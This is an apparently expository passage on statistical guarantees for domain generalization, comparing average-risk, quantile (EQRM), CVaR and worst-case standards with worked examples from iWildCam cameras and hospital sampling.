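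The same model complexity minimizes both of Li and colleagues' bounds, so they also argue that a strategy that works well on average should work in the worst case. However, a predictor with lower average risk can have higher worst-case risk, as is the case with predictors A and B in the first section.

Under the guarantee in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), a preprint from September 2026, few examples are enough only if the new domains are close to the training domains. The paper studies training with a penalty on complex predictors and bounds the average risk over a given set of new domains. The bound adds two terms to the training loss. One shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The other is proportional to the average distance between the training domains and the new ones, and Zheng acknowledges that training cannot reduce it. For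 a loss between 0 and 1, even an average distance of 0.1, where the maximum is about 0.83, adds 0.28 to the bound.

The term that shrinks also rests on an incorrect inequality. With ten domains, one example in each, and losses that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, all ten losses equal 1 with probability $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand. Zheng's formula gives an upper bound of $e^{-500}$ on this probability. McDiarmid's inequality, the standard result behind the formula, gives $e^{-5}$, which is consistent with the true value. Zheng's later bounds use the incorrect version, so they do not show that a few domains are enough.

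For a large neural network, a team can avoid these bounds on classes by holding out some domains for testing. The 48 test cameras of iWildCam are enough for the calculation at the start of this section. If they are independent draws, the second-largest of the 48 true risks bounds the 0.9-quantile with about 96 percent confidence, however flexible the network is. The team must choose one predictor before looking at those cameras. If the bound is too high, the team has to train a better predictor and either test it on new cameras or correct for testing more than one predictor on the same cameras.

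## What the probabilistic guarantee assumes and leaves out

The impossibility results also apply to quantile guarantees. If a meta-distribution puts all its probability on a camera where a predictor is always wrong, the predictor's chance of success is zero. The guarantee is possible only because the training and test domains come from the same meta-distribution $Q$. This is also a restriction, but on how often domains occur rather than on what they may contain.

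The stated threshold may be wrong if new domains do not come from $Q$. Even if they do, the threshold can be correct but too high to be useful when the domains conflict with one another.

### Drawing domains independently

Eastwood and colleagues admit that domains are rarely independent draws, since hospitals share funders and service providers. They propose changing how researchers collect data, by selecting 100 US hospitals at random and labeling data from them. A predictor trained on this data at the desired level $\alpha$ and deployed at all US hospitals should then succeed at roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of them. They concede that this may seem expensive, slow and vulnerable to changes such as new hospitals.

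The proposal has a clear advantage over assumptions about the type of shift, because a team can make its hospitals a random sample by drawing them from a list, whereas careful data collection cannot make covariate shift true. Li and colleagues also regard independent draws from an arbitrary meta-distribution as a comparatively mild assumption. It places few limits on how domains differ, but it requires researchers to select them by independent random draws, and many real data sets do not meet that requirement.

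Shared suppliers don't weaken the guarantee if hospitals are selected individually at random. Suppose the predictor fails at every hospital that buys its staining chemicals from one company, and that company supplies a tenth of all hospitals. A random sample of 100 hospitals will include about ten of its customers, so the share of failures in the sample is a fair estimate of the true share. The guarantee weakens when a team recruits hospitals in groups. If the team picks ten suppliers at random and recruits ten customers of each, and the supplier determines the risk, it has only ten independent draws. By the earlier calculation for fresh test domains, ten draws support a level of 0.74 at 95 percent confidence, while 100 support 0.97.

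Suppliers also matter after deployment. If a company that serves 30 percent of hospitals changes its product, all its customers change at once, and a failure rate of 5 percent can jump to 35 percent. Selecting training hospitals at random doesn't protect against this, because none of them used the new product. Similarly, if a hundred hospitals are all sampled in the same year, the data contain only one draw of a year. Eastwood and colleagues leave such dependence to future work, which they suggest could use knowledge of how domains are related, for instance in time. More recent theory, including *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, has mostly kept the assumption that training domains are drawn independently.

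Selective data collection is harder to fix, because a hospital on the list can decline to take part. Suppose a fifth of hospitals have no staff to label slides and contribute nothing. A level of 0.95 among the others guarantees success at only 76 percent of all hospitals ($0.95\times0.8=0.76$). *Rural Readiness* starts from a similar case. Research centers with plenty of data develop diagnostic tools on their own patients, while rural populations far from these centers may differ in diet, environmental exposure and genes. These rural populations have the most to gain from a predictor trained elsewhere but are the least likely to be in the sample.

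Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*. Following the statistician Peter Walley, they argue that assuming a meta-distribution amounts to assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution, which is the assumption domain generalization was supposed to drop. They are right about the average risk, which is the risk in the average domain. The quantile does not reduce to the risk in that domain, as the example with shuffled photographs showed. But the objection still applies to the domains themselves, because the probabilistic approach treats them as independent draws from one distribution, just as ordinary learning treats examples.

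It can be hard to tell from results whether the assumption holds. Eastwood and colleagues trained predictors for iWildCam by minimizing a smoothed estimate of the quantile, a method called empirical quantile risk minimization (EQRM). At $\alpha=0.9$, the mean risk on the 48 test cameras was 0.98, compared with 1.31 for ERM, even though ERM is the method that minimizes average risk. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that they may not be draws from $Q$, since test domains in WILDS tend to be harder. The second explanation is less likely because iWildCam's cameras were divided at random.

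### Domains that contradict each other

Suppose there are two labels, and let $\bar e$ be a copy of domain $e$ with every label reversed. As in the label-flip argument, the two risks of any predictor add up to 1. If $Q$ gives each of the two domains probability 1/2, a threshold that holds with probability above 1/2 must hold in both, so for every predictor $f$ and every $\alpha>1/2$,

$$F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha)=\max\big\{R^e(f),\,R^{\bar e}(f)\big\}\;\ge\;\tfrac12 .$$

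A coin flip achieves 1/2, and no better guarantee is possible here, even with perfectly independent draws and unlimited domains and examples. At $\alpha=1/2$ or below, however, the predictor can ignore one of the domains, so the best threshold drops to 0 if the photograph fully determines the label in $e$.

When the domains have unequal probabilities, a small increase in $\alpha$ can produce a much worse predictor. Let $e$ have probability 0.9 and $\bar e$ have probability 0.1. At $\alpha=0.9$, the best predictor is right on every photograph from $e$ and has a threshold of 0. At $\alpha=0.95$, the threshold has to cover both domains. The accurate predictor's threshold rises to 1, so the objective selects a coin flip, which has a threshold of 0.5. Raising $\alpha$ by 0.05 therefore replaces a predictor that is always right in 90 percent of draws with one that ignores the photograph.

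The probabilistic guarantee therefore still requires compatible domains, but not every domain has to be compatible. Some predictor must do well on a set of domains with total probability $\alpha$. The worst-case objective requires a predictor that does well on every domain in the uncertainty set, and the theorem by Dwork and colleagues keeps this stricter condition.

More information about the test domain can resolve some contradictions. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* gives the classifier partial information about the domain, called metadata, and suggests using the distribution of the domain's unlabeled inputs, which is often available. In the earlier example of the impala and the peccary, the other animals in a camera's photographs may well reveal the continent. But unlabeled photographs cannot separate $e$ from $\bar e$, because the two domains have exactly the same inputs.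 A single labeled photograph can separate them if the photograph determines the label in each domain, but then the learner has labeled test data and the problem is no longer domain generalization.

### Deployment under another meta-distribution

Let $Q'$ be the meta-distribution of the domains in which people will use the predictor, and let $G$ be the set of domains where its risk is at most $t$. The guarantee from training is $Q(G)\ge\alpha$. The lower bound this gives on $Q'(G)$ depends on how we measure the difference between $Q$ and $Q'$.

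Let $\eta$ be the total variation distance between $Q$ and $Q'$. The probability of any set of domains, including $G$, then differs by at most $\eta$, so

$$Q'(G)\;\ge\;Q(G)-\eta\;\ge\;\alpha-\eta .$$

The success probability therefore falls by at most $\eta$. Alternatively, suppose no kind of domain becomes more than $B$ times as common, so that $Q'(A)\le B\,Q(A)$ for every set $A$. Applying this to the set of domains outside $G$ gives

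$$1-Q'(G)\;\le\;B\,\big(1-Q(G)\big)\;\le\;B(1-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha=0.95$ and $B=4$, the failure probability is at most 20 percent. Both inequalities hold for every set of domains, including sets that depend on the training data, so the confidence $1-\delta$ stays the same.

Neither bound can be improved without further information, because the shift may consist entirely of failing domains becoming more common. If the share of failing domains rises from 5 to 20 percent and the proportions among the other domains stay the same, then $\eta=0.15$ and $B=4$, and both bounds equal the new share of 20 percent. With the same $\eta$ and $B$ but a different starting share, the two bounds differ.

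| Level $\alpha$ in training | Largest failure rate if $\eta=0.15$ | Largest failure rate if $B=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 16% | 4% |
| 0.999 | 15.1% | 0.4% |

A higher $\alpha$ helps a lot against a shift with a bounded density ratio but hardly at all against a total variation shift, where the bound never falls below $\eta$. A team that wants 95 percent success after a shift with $B=4$ must train for $\alpha=1-0.05/4=0.9875$. To confirm that level with 95 percent confidence, it needs 239 fresh test domains, compared with 59 for $\alpha=0.95$.

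*On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) compares such corrections for control engineering. It takes 25 normal distributions, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. For each measure of distance, it finds the central distribution that covers all 25 with the smallest radius. Suppose an engineer wants at most a 1 percent chance of violating a constraint under any of the 25. With the density ratio, whose limit here is 2.05, the engineer can design for 0.49 percent under the central distribution. With total variation, the radius is 0.24, so the correction allows no violations.

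The density ratio is finite only if every kind of domain in deployment could also have occurred in training, as Heinlein and colleagues note. A camera model that did not exist when the team sampled its cameras has probability zero under $Q$, so no finite $B$ covers it. Total variation can handle this case. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) relates total variation to Huber's contamination model from robust statistics, in which a fixed fraction of a data set comes from an arbitrary distribution. If a tenth of the deployed cameras are of an arbitrary new kind and the rest follow $Q$, a level of 0.95 falls to $0.9\times0.95=0.855$ at worst, slightly above the general bound of 0.85.

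An ecologist who knows the installation plans can sometimes estimate $\eta$ or $B$, which cannot be determined from the training data. If dry sites made up 5 percent of the sampled cameras and will make up 20 percent of the new ones, and dry sites and other sites each stay as they were, then $B=4$. A worst-case restriction requires the same kind of outside knowledge, although a limit on proportions may be easier to judge than the causes of the label.

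### What happens in the excluded domains

A quantile guarantee places no limit on the risk in the remaining $1-\alpha$ of domains. The highest risk can be far above the quantile, as Eastwood and colleagues found on OGB-MolPCBA, a WILDS dataset whose domains are groups of molecules with the same structural core. The 0.99-quantile of ERM's risk over 43,793 test domains was 0.49, but the highest risk was 16.04. EQRM at $\alpha=0.99$ lowered the quantile only slightly, to 0.46, but reduced the highest risk to 7.16. The domains contain only 3.6 molecules on average, so the most extreme values may come from one or two molecules.

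On iWildCam, EQRM at $\alpha=0.75$ lowered the 0.75-quantile from ERM's 2.25 to 1.50, but the risk at the worst camera rose from 5.25 to 5.45. At $\alpha=0.9$ and 0.99, the highest risk also fell, to 4.48 and 3.55 respectively. Minimizing a quantile therefore need not harm the excluded domains, but the objective doesn't prevent such harm. CVaR accounts for the risks of those domains, but with the extra caution described earlier.

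Which people are in the excluded domains matters as much as how badly the predictor performs there. If 4 percent of hospitals are rural and the predictor fails at all of them, it can still meet a guarantee at $\alpha=0.95$. The team could instead require a level of 0.95 among rural hospitals separately, which takes 59 fresh rural hospitals for 95 percent confidence. A random sample from the full list would need about 1,475 hospitals to include that many, so the team would have to sample rural hospitals deliberately.

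Separate guarantees for each group cover only the groups listed in advance. Failures may also depend on an unrecorded feature, such as the age of a microscope, in which case the same few hospitals keep receiving bad predictions while the overall share of failures looks acceptable.

### When an adversary picks the domain

A domain's probability doesn't matter if someone can choose the domain. Suppose many banks use the same fraud detector, and it works well at 95 percent of them. Fraudsters can test every bank and then target only the 5 percent where it fails. In terms of the bounds above, $Q'$ then puts all its probability on failing domains, so the success probability is zero regardless of $\alpha$.

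A guarantee against such an adversary requires a limit on the adversary's choices. Li and colleagues describe work by Rosenfeld and colleagues in which an adversary picks a new domain at each step, but only from mixtures of a finite list of known domains. Those mixtures form an uncertainty set, so this is again a worst-case approach.

*Rural Readiness* lets an adversary choose the training domains and the test domain without any limit on how they differ, and weakens the guarantee instead. Let $\mathcal{F}_\beta$ be the set of predictors in the class whose error is at most $\beta$ in every training domain. The learner must find a predictor $\hat f$ that, with high confidence, satisfies

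$$R^{e}(\hat f)\;\le\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\beta}R^{e}(f)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every possible domain } e .$$

The learner only has to do about as well as the worst predictor that the training data have not ruled out. In the ocelot example, the tree-based and coat-based predictors both remain, so the guarantee allows the learner to miss every ocelot at a camera without the tree. If enough ocelots appear without the tree at even one training camera, the tree-based predictor exceeds $\beta$ there and is ruled out, and the guarantee improves. The guarantee is informative exactly when the training domains have ruled out the bad predictors, but this approach does not overcome the impossibility results either.

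The guarantee requires a lot of labeled data, with the total number of examples growing roughly in proportion to $kd$ for $k$ training domains and the hardest class with VC dimension $d$. If the comparison set also includes predictors that fail in a small share $\gamma$ of the training domains, $k$ is replaced by $1/\gamma$. With 1,000 domains and $\gamma=0.01$, this reduces the data needed to about a tenth, apart from logarithmic factors. The reduction comes from comparing against a larger set of predictors, whose worst member may do worse on the new domain. When domains are random draws, the paper's bound on the share of failing new domains also includes $\gamma$ itself. Ignoring a few training domains is reasonable if they are anomalies, but they could equally be the rural hospitals that motivated the work.

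A few labels from the test domain do not reduce the required training data in the worst case. *Rural Readiness* proves that the lower bound remains until there are nearly enough test labels to learn from the test domain alone. In easier problems, such as choosing between $e$ and $\bar e$, a few labels can still be decisive.

### Using one predictor in many domains

A level of 0.95 describes one new domain at a time. If a team installs the predictor in 20 independent domains and each has exactly a 95 percent chance of success, the probability that all 20 succeed is

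$$0.95^{20}\approx0.36 .$$

On average, one of the 20 fails. The confidence $1-\delta$ applies only once, because the team draws its training data only once. At $\delta=0.05$, the chance that the training data are good and all 20 domains succeed is at least $0.95\times0.36$, or about 34 percent.

Each domain needs a success probability of $0.95^{1/20}$, or about 0.9974, for a 95 percent chance that all 20 domains succeed. Confirming this level at 95 percent confidence takes 1,169 fresh test domains, about twenty times as many as confirming a level of 0.95.

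Dependence between the new domains can raise or lower the chance that the predictor works in all of them. If all 20 hospitals use the same supplier and its product alone determines whether the predictor works, it works in all 20 with probability 0.95 and fails in all 20 with probability 0.05. Both probabilities are much higher than they would be if the hospitals were independent. At the other extreme, the predictor always fails in exactly one hospital, so the chance that it works in all 20 is zero. The expected number of failures is one in all these cases, so knowing the level $\alpha$ is not enough to tell them apart.

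Eastwood and colleagues propose deploying the predictor at every hospital in the country, which makes some failures practically certain. Across 5,000 hospitals, a level of 0.95 allows 250 failures. Whether this is acceptable depends largely on whether anyone would notice the failures and could switch the predictor off.

### Choosing between the standards

The person who trains a predictor often does not know how cautious it should be. Singh and colleagues give the example of an engineer with data from European hospitals who does not know where doctors will use the software or how much risk they will accept. Their method trains one model for a range of CVaR levels, and the doctor chooses a level at deployment. This helps when doctors disagree about how cautious to be, but it gives them no evidence that a particular hospital resembles the training hospitals.

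*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) also addresses unknown levels of risk. Its method predicts a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions, and then chooses one that keeps CVaR low. The paper reports that this avoided catastrophic decisions in experiments, including some under distribution shift, with little loss of average performance. The method deals with uncertainty about individual predictions, so it complements a guarantee over domains but cannot replace one.

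The average risk suits someone who bears all the errors, such as the owner of a whole network of cameras. A quantile suits a team that can sample domains at random from the population it will serve and can tolerate or repair a known share of failures. If the severity of those failures also matters, CVaR is better.

A worst-case guarantee is the right standard if an adversary chooses the domain or if a single failure is unacceptable, as in the safety-critical systems that Li and colleagues mention. The guarantee is useful only to the extent that the choice of uncertainty set is justified.

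A hospital can also test the predictor on its own patients' slides before relying on it. If the predictor is right on all 59 of 59 randomly chosen slides, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the error rate there is below 5 percent, whatever meta-distribution the hospital came from.
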